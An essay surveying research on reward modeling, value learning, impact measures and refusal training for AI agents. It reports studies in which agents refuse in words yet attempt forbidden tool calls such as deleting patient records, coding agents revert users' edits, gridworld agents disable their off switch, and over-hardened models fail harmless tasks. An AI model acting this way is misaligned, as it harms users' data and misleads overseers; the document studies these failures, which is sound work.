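Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) explicitly linked their method to value learning in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, writing that it could be seen as an instance of cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) in which the human takes part only by stating preferences. People compared pairs of one- to two-second clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game, and the agent trained on a reward model fitted to their choices. On eight robotics tasks, agents trained with 700 comparisons nearly matched agents trained on the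 true reward. With 900 comparisons, collected in less than an hour, a simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips, for which it is hard to write a reward function by hand.

This early system had more in common with value learning than many later systems did. Christiano and colleagues trained several reward predictors, usually three, and asked people to compare the clips on which the predictors disagreed most. They also kept collecting comparisons while the agent learned. When they instead trained the predictors only on comparisons from the start, an agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and it kept repeating the same rally.

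"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" used a crude method to choose questions, and on some tasks the method did worse than picking clips at random. The paper left a better method, asking the question whose answer would be most valuable, for future work. The training program chose the questions to improve its predictors, and the agent had no way to ask any.

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), a research plan by Jan Leike and colleagues at DeepMind, describes CIRL as "a formal model of reward modeling" and credits it with two insights that motivated the plan. It also gives reasons not to solve CIRL games directly. Someone still has to specify the robot's prior over reward functions, which may be no easier than specifying the reward. An optimal solution also assumes that designers can tell the human exactly how to behave. If they could, the human might simply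 send the reward parameter θ to the robot in an agreed code, leaving an ordinary reinforcement learning problem, but real users have no such parameter to send.

This mapping does much better on the descent test than the one between KL penalties and quantilizers. However, reward models descend more clearly from alignment research in general than from CIRL. Christiano and colleagues say that their algorithm follows the same basic approach as work by Riad Akrour and colleagues from 2012 and 2014, before CIRL existed. Aaron Wilson and colleagues had also used Bayesian inference to learn from comparisons in 2012. The new contribution in 2017 was to make the approach work with large neural networks and a practical amount of human effort.

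Christiano's later post *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* describes the strategy behind this work as having people evaluate a model's actions and training the model to produce the ones they rate highly. He contrasts this with trying to write down the human utility function. The aim was to get a simple method working so that researchers could study its failures and build better methods. At the time, most machine learning researchers thought human evaluations were too expensive to train on.

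Christiano also argues that it would have become increasingly inevitable for others to develop RLHF. One commenter disagreed, pointing out that no capabilities-focused lab except Anthropic, where many of the same people worked, had built its own RLHF pipeline before ChatGPT. Both could be partly right. Learning from comparisons came before CIRL, so it did not depend on CIRL. But alignment researchers may well have brought it to language models sooner than anyone else would have.

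### What a reward model learns

Developers usually make a reward model out of a language model. As Lambert, in *Reward Modeling*, explains, they add a small layer that converts the model's internal representation of a prompt and answer into one number. They then interpret the gap between two answers' scores using the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for estimating strengths from paired comparisons. If answers A and B have scores r(A) and r(B), the predicted probability that a rater prefers A is

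1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

A gap of 1.1 gives about 75 percent, and a gap of 2.2 gives about 90 percent. Chess ratings work similarly, since the difference between two players' ratings gives an estimate of who will win.

Training adjusts the network to minimize the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the answer the rater chose. With a gap of 1.1, the loss is 0.29 if the rater picks the higher-scoring answer and 1.39 if the rater picks the other. If three quarters of raters prefer A, the average loss is lowest when A's score is higher by ln 3, or about 1.1. The network therefore learns to match the share of raters who choose each answer.

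A reward model's predictions of which answer raters will prefer depend only on the differences between scores. Adding 100 to the score of every answer to a prompt would not change them, so no particular score marks the point below which an answer is worse than doing nothing. If developers want the scores to show when a model should do nothing, they have to include doing nothing among the options that raters compare.

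The gap also combines things that a value learner would keep apart. A 75 percent preference for A could mean that everyone slightly prefers A but sometimes picks B by mistake, or that three quarters of people firmly want A and the rest firmly want B. In the second case it would be worth finding out which kind of person is asking, but the score doesn't show which case applies. Lambert adds in *The Nature of Preferences* that people's preferences change over time, even while labeling a long series of examples, and that the way a screen displays the options can affect which one they pick.

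The table compares CIRL with the 2017 system and the standard reward model for language models.

| Part | CIRL | Christiano and colleagues | Standard reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| What represents people's wishes | A probability distribution over reward functions | The average of several predictors | One score per answer |
| When learning happens | Throughout, while the robot acts | Throughout training | Before each round of reinforcement learning |
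| What it tries to predict | What the human values | Which clip a person will choose | Which answer a rater will choose |
| What the human does | Acts, teaches and answers questions | Compares clips | Compares answers |
| Why the agent would ask | The answer helps it earn more reward | It cannot ask | Raters scored asking highly |

The standard recipe drops even the 2017 system's use of disagreement between predictors. Developers can retrain the reward model between rounds, which restores some of the benefit of continued learning, but the deployed assistant does not update the reward model as it talks to a user.

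### When an assistant should ask

Suppose an assistant is deciding whether to delete some files that look like duplicates. Deleting them is worth +1 if the user would welcome it (a 70 percent chance) and −1 if the user needs the files (a 30 percent chance). Doing nothing is worth 0, and asking first subtracts 0.1 because it takes the user's time.

Deleting the files without asking is worth 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 on average. If the assistant asks first, it deletes them only when the user says yes, so asking is worth 0.7 minus a 0.1 penalty for asking, or 0.6. An agent in an assistance game would therefore ask, and would do so whenever the penalty was less than 0.3, the value of the information.

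Now suppose developers replace the distribution with a point estimate and train a policy on that. Deleting the files scores 0.4 for every user. The user's answer can't change that score, so asking before deleting only lowers the total to 0.3. The policy will learn to delete without asking unless raters like the question enough to raise the score for asking by more than 0.1.

Raters might do so, and then the trained policy would behave like the value learner in this case. The two could still differ in situations unlike those the raters saw. A value learner asks whenever its uncertainty makes a question worthwhile, including about things nobody anticipated. A policy trained on scores has to generalize from examples of good and bad questions, so it might ask when the answer is obvious or fail to ask when the stakes are new.

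A reward model trained on comparisons may not even learn the right average. Suppose that deleting some files without asking is worth 1 to the 70 percent of users who would welcome it and −10 to the 30 percent who need the files. Deleting is then worth −2.3 on average, while asking first is still worth 0.6. Suppose each rater compares deleting with doing nothing, and chooses according to the Bradley-Terry formula, using their own gain or loss as the score. Those who would welcome the deletion choose it 73 percent of the time, and those who need the files almost never do. Deleting still wins about 51 percent of all comparisons, so the reward model scores it slightly above doing nothing. The comparisons mostly reflect how many people prefer each option and underweight how much each person gains or loses.

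A defender of reward modeling could reply with a theorem about CIRL. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues considered games in which the robot first learns from the human and then acts alone, without learning more. In the second phase, the robot's best policy is to maximize the average reward function under its beliefs. Once learning has ended, the robot therefore does no worse by replacing its distribution over reward functions with a single estimate, provided that the estimate is this average.

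This defense is good for a system that can't consult anyone, such as an agent that must finish a job overnight, but weak for a chatbot, whose user can answer questions at any time. Language models are among the few AI systems that can ask a person almost anything in plain words, so the missing part of value learning is unusually relevant to them.

### Whose values the scores contain

A reward model can predict choices well without having learned what people value. One sign of this is that, in the 2017 experiments, agents trained on a reward learned from 1,400 simulated comparisons did slightly better than agents trained on the true reward. Christiano and colleagues suggested that the learned reward was also high for anything that usually leads to reward later. This helps training but mixes up means and ends. Someone who buys a train ticket to get to a meeting no longer wants the ticket if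 the meeting is canceled, but a system that had learned to value tickets for themselves would keep buying them.

Raters can also only judge what they see. Soares gave the example of an operator whose friend has to go into hiding. One system takes the friend to safety, while another abandons the friend, reports that all is well and spends the savings on the operator. An operator who trusts the reports would prefer the second system, but almost nobody would if they knew the facts. A rater who reads that a model's code passed every test is in a similar position, and over-optimizing the score can widen the gap between what raters approve and what they would approve if they knew the facts.

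*SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) measured how closely a reward model matches the people whose choices trained it. It tested two small open reward models from OpenAssistant on Anthropic's public set of 160,800 comparisons about helpful and harmless answers. The first model had not trained on Anthropic's data and agreed with the human choice on 57 percent of the pairs. The second agreed on only 74 percent, even though it had trained on these same comparisons. On 8 percent of the pairs, the first model agreed with people and the second did not.

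The 26 percent figure sounds worse than it is. If raters split 75–25 on every pair, a reward model that predicted the split perfectly would still contradict a quarter of their choices. Many pairs were also nearly indistinguishable. GPT-4 Turbo, which Revel and colleagues used as a second judge, found no difference in helpfulness or harmlessness in 73 percent of them. It agreed with the human choice on only 34 percent of the pairs that both reward models got wrong, which suggests that some human labels were faulty. Training also moved the scores in the intended direction. With other features held constant, a harmless answer scored 0.85 points lower than a harmful one in the first model and 2.09 points higher in the second.

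In another test, Revel and colleagues had a language model rewrite 1 percent of the pairs in a different tone while keeping the meaning. Agreement with the human choices fell from 74 to 71 percent, and changes in how positive the text sounded explained part of the drop. The effect was small, but this result is more worrying for the mapping, because a model of people's values should not change its ranking when an answer merely sounds more cheerful.

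Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) give stronger evidence against the mapping in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*. They had ten leading open reward models, some built on Meta's Llama and others on Google's Gemma, score single words as answers to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Models built on Llama tended to favor words about individual achievement, such as "success" and "freedom," while those built on Gemma tended to favor words about relationships, such as "love" and "friends." Earlier work by Christian had found this contrast even between two reward models that the same developer had trained on the same comparisons.

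Christian and colleagues found the same difference in the underlying language models before any reward training. They then trained their own reward models from both language models, using identical data and settings. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap narrowed during the first third of training and then stopped closing. About 100,000 comparisons from another dataset largely removed it, but reward models built on Qwen, a third family, still differed from the other two after 100,000. A large gap also remained after more than 630,000 comparisons in another team's models, which were trained with a method designed to preserve the base model's abilities.

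Those results show that identical evidence from people can produce reward models with different values, but they concern only two dimensions of value and mostly one-word answers, so they do not show how different two finished assistants would be. The influence of a prior is not a fault in itself, since Dewey's agent and the robot in CIRL have priors too. But a value learner would remain uncertain wherever human evidence was too thin to outweigh its prior, while a reward model gives "freedom" or "love" a high score with no indication that the preference came from pretraining. Comparing several reward models built on one base model might not reveal the problem, because all of them would share the bias. A KL penalty would not correct it either, since the reference policy usually comes from a pretrained model with similar biases.

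A more basic objection is that preferences are a poor substitute for values. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Ahmed, Birhane and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 94 papers on value alignment and found that most never define values and rely on preferences instead. It builds on a 2024 critique by Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, who argue that preferences leave out much of what values mean to people and that people can't always weigh their values on a single scale. For example, two raters might both choose a blunt medical answer, one because it is honest and the other because it is short. Their choices look the same in the data, but they would disagree about a long, honest answer.

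This objection also applies to formal value learning. CIRL assumes that the human has a single reward function and knows it, which is hardly more realistic than assuming that a rater's choice expresses a value. So the objection is a good reason to doubt that either approach captures human values, but little reason to think that reward modeling is a poor copy of CIRL. The stronger evidence for that is that a reward model doesn't represent uncertainty, so it can absorb its base model's biases without any indication that its scores might be wrong.

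### A full assistance game in Minecraft

In 2025 Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues showed that the fuller proposal can work in a more complicated setting than the early CIRL games. They built an assistance game in Minecraft, a video game about building with blocks. The human player has a house in mind, and the assistant has to help build it without seeing the plan. There are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, too many for the assistant to consider one by one.

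Their method, AssistanceZero, extends AlphaZero, DeepMind's program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself. AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search through possible future moves. AssistanceZero adds predictions of what the human will do next and how much reward an action will bring, so the search can account for uncertainty about the goal. The assistant did better than those trained with ordinary reinforcement learning or by imitation. When real people played with it, they needed significantly fewer actions to finish their buildings.

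AssistanceZero keeps the parts that reward modeling drops. The assistant does not know the goal, updates its predictions as it works, and plans with that uncertainty in mind. This result weakens the argument that assistance games can't scale beyond toy problems and that labs therefore had to use a cruder version. However, a Minecraft house is an arrangement of blocks, so a computer can check exactly how close the players are to finishing it. Nobody has an equally clear description of everything a user might want from a general-purpose assistant, or an accurate model of how people behave when they want it. Leike and colleagues raised both difficulties in 2018.

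### Verifiers and written principles

According to Lambert, developers still do most preference training with Bradley-Terry reward models. But they now also rely on two other sources of reward that use far fewer human comparisons.

The first is a verifier, such as the test suites and answer checkers in verifiable-reward training. A fixed program learns nothing about what people value, because the developer decides what counts as success. Some verifiers are neural networks, and Lambert describes two types. Outcome reward models learn from correct and incorrect solutions to predict, at each token, whether the final answer will be right. Process reward models learn from labels on individual steps of reasoning. Both learn a standard of correctness that somebody has already chosen. If a test suite never checks whether a program deletes the user's files, it has the kind of gap that worried Soares,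 and nothing in the training encourages the model to ask whether deleting them is acceptable. Replacing reward models with verifiers therefore moves the frontier pipeline further from value learning.

The second source is a set of written principles. In constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, a language model compares pairs of answers according to such principles, and developers train a reward model on its choices. OpenAI's deliberative alignment, from 2024, trains models to recall and reason about the company's safety policies before they answer. In both cases, the company's written text guides much of the training that raters' choices used to guide.

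Training on written principles looks like value specification, the approach that value learning was meant to replace, because the company picks the values and writes them down. But a written principle leaves much more open than a utility function does. A rule against helping with serious harm doesn't list every harm, so the model has to apply what it learned about the word "harm" from a great deal of human writing. Soares used the phrase "do what I mean" for a system that uses a model of its operators to work out what they intend. Training on principles is closer to that than to hand-coding a goal.

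Value learning and value specification are not strict opposites. *What is ambitious value learning?*, a forum post, presents ambitious value learning as a proposed solution to the specification problem, the problem of defining the behavior people would want from an AI. A more useful way to distinguish them is by how the system responds to new evidence. If Dewey's agent learns that people care about something it had overlooked, the weights on its utility functions change, and so does its next action. A model trained on written principles keeps those principles until the company revises the document and trains it again. By that standard, training on principles is value specification in which the model has learned how to interpret the words.

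Anyone can read published principles and object to them, while the values in a reward model are hard to discover without experiments like those of Christian and colleagues. But people have less direct influence on the result when model judges replace human raters, and Ahmed and colleagues warn that this could close off other ways of contesting the values in AI systems. The base model's biases may matter here too. If two reward models trained on the same comparisons can end up with different values, two language models may interpret the same principle differently.

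The closest match to narrow value learning in current assistants probably occurs within a conversation. An assistant may read a user's earlier messages, infer that they want the appointment on Tuesday, and ask whether a colleague has to attend. It is then learning the user's goals from evidence while it acts, and each reply can change its next step. This is much of what Christiano described, and it requires no change to a reward model. But the assistant asks because its training favored asking in similar cases, whereas the agent in an assistance game asks because the benefit of the answer outweighs the penalty for asking. In the example of the duplicate files, nothing guarantees that the assistant will ask when the penalty is 0.1 and stop asking when it exceeds 0.3.

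## Is refusing a harmful request a way of limiting impact?

Refusal training and impact measures both restrain an AI system. Refusal training teaches a model to decline based on what a user asks for, whereas an impact measure penalizes an agent for what its own plan would change, even when the request is innocent. The difference matters most once a model can act as well as write. Several experiments published in 2026 found models refusing a task in words while also trying to carry it out.

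### From low impact to attainable utility

In *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (2017), Stuart Armstrong and Benjamin Levinstein proposed subtracting a penalty from an AI's reward for making the world differ from one in which nobody switched the AI on. But every action changes countless details, such as the positions of air molecules, so designers have to decide which differences count. They also have to allow the effect they want, since curing a disease, for example, has a large impact.

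Victoria Krakovna and colleagues, in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018), looked instead at which situations an agent could still bring about. They define the reachability of a situation as

max E[γᴺ]

where N is the number of steps the agent needs to get there, γ is a discount factor a little below 1, and the maximum is over everything the agent could do. With γ = 0.9, a situation two steps away has a reachability of 0.81, and one that the agent can never reach has a reachability of 0. Relative reachability penalizes the agent for lowering these numbers, on average, compared with a baseline. Moving a vase costs little because the agent can move it back. Breaking the vase costs more, because every situation with an intact vase is then out of reach.

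*Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) extended this from situations to goals. The paper expected designers to get the reward wrong at first and correct it later, which helps only if the agent hasn't done something irreversible by then. A factory robot that has wrecked expensive equipment can't undo the damage, even with the right instructions. The agent doesn't know what the corrected goal will be, but if it stays able to pursue many goals, it will probably be able to pursue that one too.

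In attainable utility preservation (AUP), the designer therefore supplies a set of auxiliary goals, each with its own reward function. Write Qᵢ(s, a) for the total reward, with later rewards discounted, that the agent could expect under auxiliary goal i if it took action a in situation s and then pursued that goal as well as possible. Write ∅ for doing nothing. The penalty is

penalty(s, a) = Σ | Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅) |

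and the agent maximizes

R(s, a) − λ · penalty(s, a) / Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

Here R is the reward for the task, λ is the weight of the penalty, and both sums run over the auxiliary goals. Dividing by the total the agent could achieve after doing nothing makes the penalty a fraction of that total, so the units of the auxiliary rewards don't matter. Like the objective with a KL penalty, this one is a reward minus a weighted penalty for departing from a default. In AUP, the default is doing nothing, and the penalty depends on changes in what the agent could achieve.

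### Deleting files with and without a backup

Suppose an agent has to free up space on a disk full of old reports. Deleting the reports earns a reward of 1, and archiving them on another disk earns 0.9 because it takes longer. The designer has supplied three auxiliary goals: answering questions about the old reports, keeping a website running, and sending invoices. If the agent does nothing, it could achieve a value of 1 on each auxiliary goal.

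Deleting the reports without a backup reduces the first goal's value to 0 and leaves the other two at 1, so the penalty is 1. Dividing this by the total of 3 and multiplying by a λ of 0.67, the default in the experiments by Turner and colleagues, gives about 0.22, so deleting is worth 0.78. If the agent can easily restore the archived reports, archiving leaves all three goals at 1, so it has no penalty and is still worth 0.9. The AUP agent therefore archives the reports, while an agent without the penalty would delete them. Any λ above 0.3 makes archiving the better choice.

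The formula penalizes gains as well as losses. If taking over an administrator's account would raise the value of each auxiliary goal from 1 to 1.5, the penalty would be 1.5, more than the penalty for deleting the reports. AUP therefore discourages an agent from acquiring power. Turner later included the work in the thesis *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022).

The example also has an obvious weakness, because deleting the reports would have carried no penalty if none of the three goals had used them. Turner and colleagues found that in small simulated worlds, as few as five randomly generated goals were enough to prevent side effects. They suggest that a modest set of goals related to the task might be enough in more complicated settings. But a real server holds thousands of things that somebody might need, and choosing goals that cover them requires some of the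 knowledge of human values that impact measures were supposed to make unnecessary.

### The choice of baseline

An impact measure needs a baseline for comparison, and Turner and colleagues considered three. The simplest is the state of the world when the agent started. This penalizes changes that would have happened anyway, such as the movement of a clock's hands, and so gives the agent a reason to stop them. The second is the state the world would have reached if the agent had never acted. Under this baseline, a robot rewarded for saving a vase from disposal can collect the reward and then throw the vase away, which returns the world to the baseline and ends the penalty.

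AUP uses a third baseline, stepwise inaction, which compares acting at each step with doing nothing from then on. Once the robot has saved the vase, it is not penalized for leaving the vase alone.

Turner and colleagues tested these choices in five gridworlds, which are small simulated worlds made of squares. Each had a side effect that the agent's reward did not mention:

- pushing a crate into a corner from which the agent can't retrieve it
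- bumping into a person who is pacing back and forth
- disabling the agent's own off switch
- saving a vase from a conveyor belt and then putting it back
- stopping a pallet that is on its way to a person

| Agent | Tests failed |
|---|---|
| No penalty | Crate, person, off switch |
| Relative reachability | Off switch, vase |
| AUP | None |
| AUP, compared with the starting state | Off switch, pallet |
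| AUP, compared with never having acted | Vase |
| AUP, penalizing only losses | Off switch |

The off switch shows why AUP penalizes gains. An agent that avoids being shut down has more options than it otherwise would, so a penalty on losses alone doesn't discourage it. Turner and colleagues expected relative reachability to pass all five tests if it also used the stepwise baseline and penalized gains, so AUP's advantage here comes more from those design choices than from using goals. Krakovna's team adopted the stepwise baseline in a later version of their paper.

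The penalized agents in the table could plan nine steps ahead with a perfect model of their world. An AUP agent that learned by trial and error failed the off-switch test because it compared situations only one step later, when disabling the switch looked almost harmless. Language models acting on real computers also lack a perfect model, so the planning agents' results probably overstate how well the penalty would work for them.

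The weight λ also has to be chosen carefully. In these worlds, reaching the goal ended the episode, so the agent could no longer pursue any auxiliary goal. It therefore took the full penalty and kept only 1 − λ of its reward. The agent never finished the task when λ was above 1, and the side effects returned when λ was too small. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) adjusts λ while the system runs, using conformal methods, which tune a threshold from past errors. This gives a guarantee on the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes. The method also allows scores other than the Q-values, which are very hard to compute outside small worlds.

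### How companies train refusals

Companies combine several methods to train models to refuse. One is ordinary reward modeling, in which raters choose the less harmful of two answers to a dangerous request. Raters who judge only harmlessness will usually prefer a flat refusal, so developers also include comparisons on helpfulness to keep the model from refusing too often.

Rule-based rewards, which OpenAI described in 2024, need fewer human judgments. The company writes short statements that could be true of an answer, such as "it declines," "it includes the dangerous detail," or "it lectures the user." A language model judges how well each statement fits, and a weighted sum of the judgments becomes part of the reward. The right answer depends on the type of request. Someone who asks for help building a weapon should get a brief refusal, while someone who mentions wanting to hurt themselves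 should get a sympathetic reply.

Classifiers are models, separate from the assistant, that read the request, the answer or both, and block the exchange if they detect a forbidden subject. The user sees a refusal whether it comes from the assistant or a classifier, but a classifier can stop an answer that the assistant would have given.

In 2025 OpenAI began replacing many refusals with what it calls safe completions, described in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025). Refusal training had taught the model to judge whether a request was harmful and then comply or decline. This works badly for questions with both good and bad uses, because a nurse and someone planning an attack might ask how a disease spreads in the same words. Under the newer method, the model first learns to reason about the company's written policies. Reinforcement learning then penalizes unsafe answers in proportion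 to their severity and rewards helpful ones, including answers that help indirectly by suggesting something safer. The model can therefore explain the general principle and leave out dangerous details.

OpenAI reports that models trained in this way were safer on dual-use questions and much more helpful, and that their remaining failures were less severe. GPT-5 and the earlier o3 differ in many other ways, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of the method, but OpenAI also ran controlled experiments. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a growing body of similar work that trains models to give reasons and alternatives. Its own method keeps the decision to refuse and changes only what the model says when it refuses.

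Safe completions are closer to an impact measure than flat refusals, because the penalty is graded and is weighed against usefulness. But the penalty depends on how much harm a user could do with the text. The training doesn't compare the model's action with doing nothing or measure what the model could still achieve afterward.

### What triggers each one

*AgentAlign* (2025), a method for training agents to refuse harmful tasks, formally defines the decision to execute or refuse as a function of the user's instruction and the list of tools the agent can use. AUP's penalty is a function of the current state of the world and a possible action. If two servers are identical except that one has a backup, AUP would penalize a deletion on the server without a backup and allow it on the other. A decision based only on the instruction and the list of tools would have to be the same for both.

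The table shows how each approach would handle five requests, assuming that refusal training works as intended and that the auxiliary goals cover the files involved.

| Request | Refusal training | AUP |
|---|---|---|
| Explain how to make a poison | Declines | Almost no penalty, because writing text hardly changes the agent's own options |
| Clean up a server, where the agent's plan would delete the only copy of some invoices | Complies | Penalizes the deletion |
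| Read a stranger's medical record | Declines | Almost no penalty, because reading leaves the record unchanged |
| Permanently delete the user's own old photos | Complies | Penalizes the deletion, although the user wants it |
| Wipe a competitor's server | Declines | Penalizes the deletion |

The two approaches agree only on the last request. In the first request, a user wants to do harm and the assistant would contribute only words. In the second, the user means no harm, and the danger comes from the agent's careless plan. Companies can also train agents specifically to avoid destructive actions, but that is a different technique from teaching them to recognize harmful requests.

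Refusal training depends on distinguishing harm from help, and an impact measure doesn't make that distinction because it treats large effects alike. Armstrong and Levinstein's broader proposal compares whole worlds, so it would count a poisoning if the AI could predict it. But it would also count the lives saved by good medical advice, since those change the world just as much.

### The best case for the mapping

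The comparison is most plausible for a chatbot that can only write. It affects the world almost entirely through what people do with its answers, so refusing is one of the few ways it can limit its impact. Like an AUP agent, it treats doing nothing as the safe choice and gives up some usefulness to avoid severe outcomes. Both become useless if designers make them too cautious. An AUP agent with λ above 1 never reaches its goal, much as a chatbot trained too heavily to refuse declines harmless questions.

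Some evidence also suggests that agents are safer when they can fall back on inaction. In *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself*, Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues (2025) told agents to quit a task when they lacked confidence that they could continue safely. Explicit instructions to quit improved safety by an average of 0.40 points on a scale from 0 to 3, while helpfulness fell by only 0.03. Among proprietary models, safety rose by 0.64. Quitting is closer to impact limitation than refusing, because an agent can quit in response to what it discovers during the task.

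Inaction isn't always safe. An agent that quits halfway through moving a database may leave it unusable, and one that refuses to answer a question about an overdose may let someone die. Attainable utility preservation (AUP) has the same weakness, because its stepwise baseline never penalizes doing nothing.

Li and Zhao (2026) could supply the strongest argument for treating refusal as a way of limiting impact, although their paper, *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment*, criticizes refusals and doesn't discuss impact measures. They argue that a safe agent needs a limit on the scope of its actions, and that refusal is the extreme case in which the permitted scope is empty. In that sense, a refusal limits impact by reducing it to zero.

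Agents mostly need options between refusing a task and doing it with no limit on impact. Li and Zhao point out that an agent can do the same job with a tool that affects one folder or with one that affects a whole account. A test that records only whether the agent refused or complied gives both the same score. In research they cite, models abstained in fewer than 1.5 percent of cases, and when they made mistakes, they tended to use more authority than the task required. So most of the unnecessary impact occurs in tasks that an agent has good reason to accept.

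The two approaches also reduce usefulness for different reasons. Li and Zhao describe models that developers had trained to reject malicious instructions hidden in the material an agent reads. These models failed at the first step of 47 to 77 percent of harmless tasks, compared with 3 percent for the original model. AUP can also make an agent too cautious, but its penalty at least depends on the size of the change an action would cause.

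The only similarity left between refusal training and limiting impact is that both penalize or forbid some behavior and treat inaction as the default. That is too general to count as a shared mechanism, since it also describes a fuse. There is also little evidence that refusal training descends from work on limiting impact, because it takes its methods from RLHF and many of its categories from content moderation.

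### Refusing in words and acting anyway

Refusal training can limit an agent's impact only if a model that refuses a task also doesn't perform it. Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026) tested this assumption in *When Saying "No" Is Not Enough*, a study for FAccT, a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing. Under controlled conditions, they gave several language models tools that could change a system's state, and examined both what the models wrote and which actions they proposed. The models repeatedly wrote refusals that fit the policy while still proposing unsafe actions. Preventing the actions from running didn't necessarily stop the models from proposing them. A record with no harmful actions may therefore show only that something outside the model blocked them.

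Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026) ran two separate experiments to measure how often agents refuse a request in words but act on it anyway. In *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents*, they asked seven older models to delete a patient's record "just for fun." Six refused in words, but four of those six still made tool calls. In one run, the agent called the deletion unethical and illegal, read the database several times, and then tried to run code that would remove the record. Each model had only one attempt, and the scoring counted any tool call as unsafe, even opening the file, whereas AUP would have penalized only the attempted deletion. The four-in-six result is therefore weak evidence about how often agents do serious damage after refusing.

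The second experiment was much larger. Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026), in *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, ran 1,500 tests on Llama 3.1 70B and Mistral 7B in a simulated bank that limited each transfer to $1,000. Each model received the same requests with no tools, with tools that let violations go through, and with tools that blocked them. With tools, Llama broke or tried to break the rules in 63 percent of plain requests and 85 percent of ambiguous ones. The figures for Mistral were 0 and 76 percent. The abstract says that both models complied perfectly in text. Without tools, Llama never violated the policy, but Mistral gave advice that did in 18 percent of runs in two of the categories.

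Newer models show the same gap. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) tested six models that were at or near the frontier in February 2026, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, on adversarial requests in areas such as medicine, finance and law. Even when the system prompt told the models to check that each action was authorized, they refused in text and also attempted a forbidden tool call in 219 runs, about 5 percent of the runs with that prompt. When Claude refused, it also attempted a forbidden call 1 percent of the time, the lowest rate of the six, while DeepSeek V3.2 had the highest, at 31 percent. The scoring used each model's final message, so some models may have called the tool first and refused afterward, though the order would matter little to a patient whose private records the model had already opened.

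In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) compared how five open models handled matched requests in chat and with tools. They wrote 384 sets of harmful requests and checked the tool calls against 20 fixed rules, such as a ban on skipping a required approval. In chat, the models refused 44 to 76 percent of the requests. With tools, they made an unsafe call on 10 to 52 percent of the requests they had refused in chat. Some of this gap may come from the wording, because the versions with tools named specific tools and the chat versions did not. Command R 7B had the smallest gap, but it made a tool call on only 11 percent of harmful requests, and all of those calls were unsafe.

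When the system prompt stressed safety, the gap fell from 25 to 3 percent for Gemma 3 27B and from 63 to 39 percent for Qwen3 14B. This counts against Li and Zhao's stronger claim that no training can make a model's actions safe because the model lacks information about what authority its user has granted. A system prompt can include at least part of that information, and both models responded to the prompt, though unevenly.

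A failure to recognize danger doesn't seem to cause the gap. *Says Block, Still Acts* (2026) found that three open models still held information about whether an action was safe when they chose what to do. But when researchers altered the models' internal activity so that they judged more actions should be blocked, their preference for taking those actions changed much less than their judgments did. Better safety judgment may therefore do little to change an agent's behavior unless training also connects that judgment to its choice of action.

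Gupta and colleagues looked for that connection in a pattern of internal activity that is stronger for harmful requests than for harmless ones. In four of the five models, the pattern weakened when tools were available, and in all five, unsafe calls were more likely when it was weak. Restoring the pattern to the strength it has in chat prevented 13 to 90 percent of the unsafe calls, depending on the model. In most of those cases, the model made no tool call rather than a safer one. In the full-disk example, an agent restrained this way would leave the reports in place and the disk full, while an AUP agent would archive the reports.

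## Are AI agents now trained or told to limit side effects?

Refusal training doesn't help when a request is innocent but the agent carries it out carelessly. For such cases, companies mention side effects in their written rules, reward agents during training for leaving users' work intact, and restrict what agents can access in their products. These measures more plausibly count as impact limitation under another name than refusal training does.

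### What the rules ask for

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025) discusses unintended harm. An assistant might misunderstand a request, for example by deleting a user's files when told to "clean up my desktop." OpenAI tells the assistant to consider which of its actions depend on assumptions about what the user wants, and to ask questions where appropriate. The assistant might also understand a task but make mistakes in carrying it out. To reduce the damage, OpenAI recommends "controlling side effects," expressing uncertainty and staying within bounds.

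OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says that agents should fill in details the user has left out "while carefully controlling real-world side effects." In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic describes its general aim in terms of character. It wants Claude to be exceptionally helpful while avoiding actions that are "unsafe, unethical, or deceptive," much as a person can have good values and also be very good at their job.

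Unlike an impact measure, these instructions rely on the model to notice a side effect, judge how much it matters and decide whether to stop. The shared term "side effect" is only weak evidence of a link, because programmers have long used it for any change code makes besides returning its result.

### Training agents to leave users' work alone

OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025) describes a more specific method. Codex is the company's coding agent, which edits files and runs commands on a user's computer or in the cloud. A simple instruction such as "clean the folder" can lead it to run commands that permanently delete data. OpenAI had also noticed that Codex models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they found edits the user had made during the task. For example, an agent fixing a bug might find unfamiliar lines in a file and restore its own earlier version,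 erasing what the user had just written.

During reinforcement learning, OpenAI had a simulated user make conflicting edits while the agent worked, and rewarded the agent for not reverting them. OpenAI also built a test of how well models preserve users' changes and avoid destructive actions, with 1 as the best possible score.

| Model | Avoidance score |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-Codex | 0.66 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex | 0.70 |
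| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 0.75 |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.76 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 0.88 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.88 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.83 |

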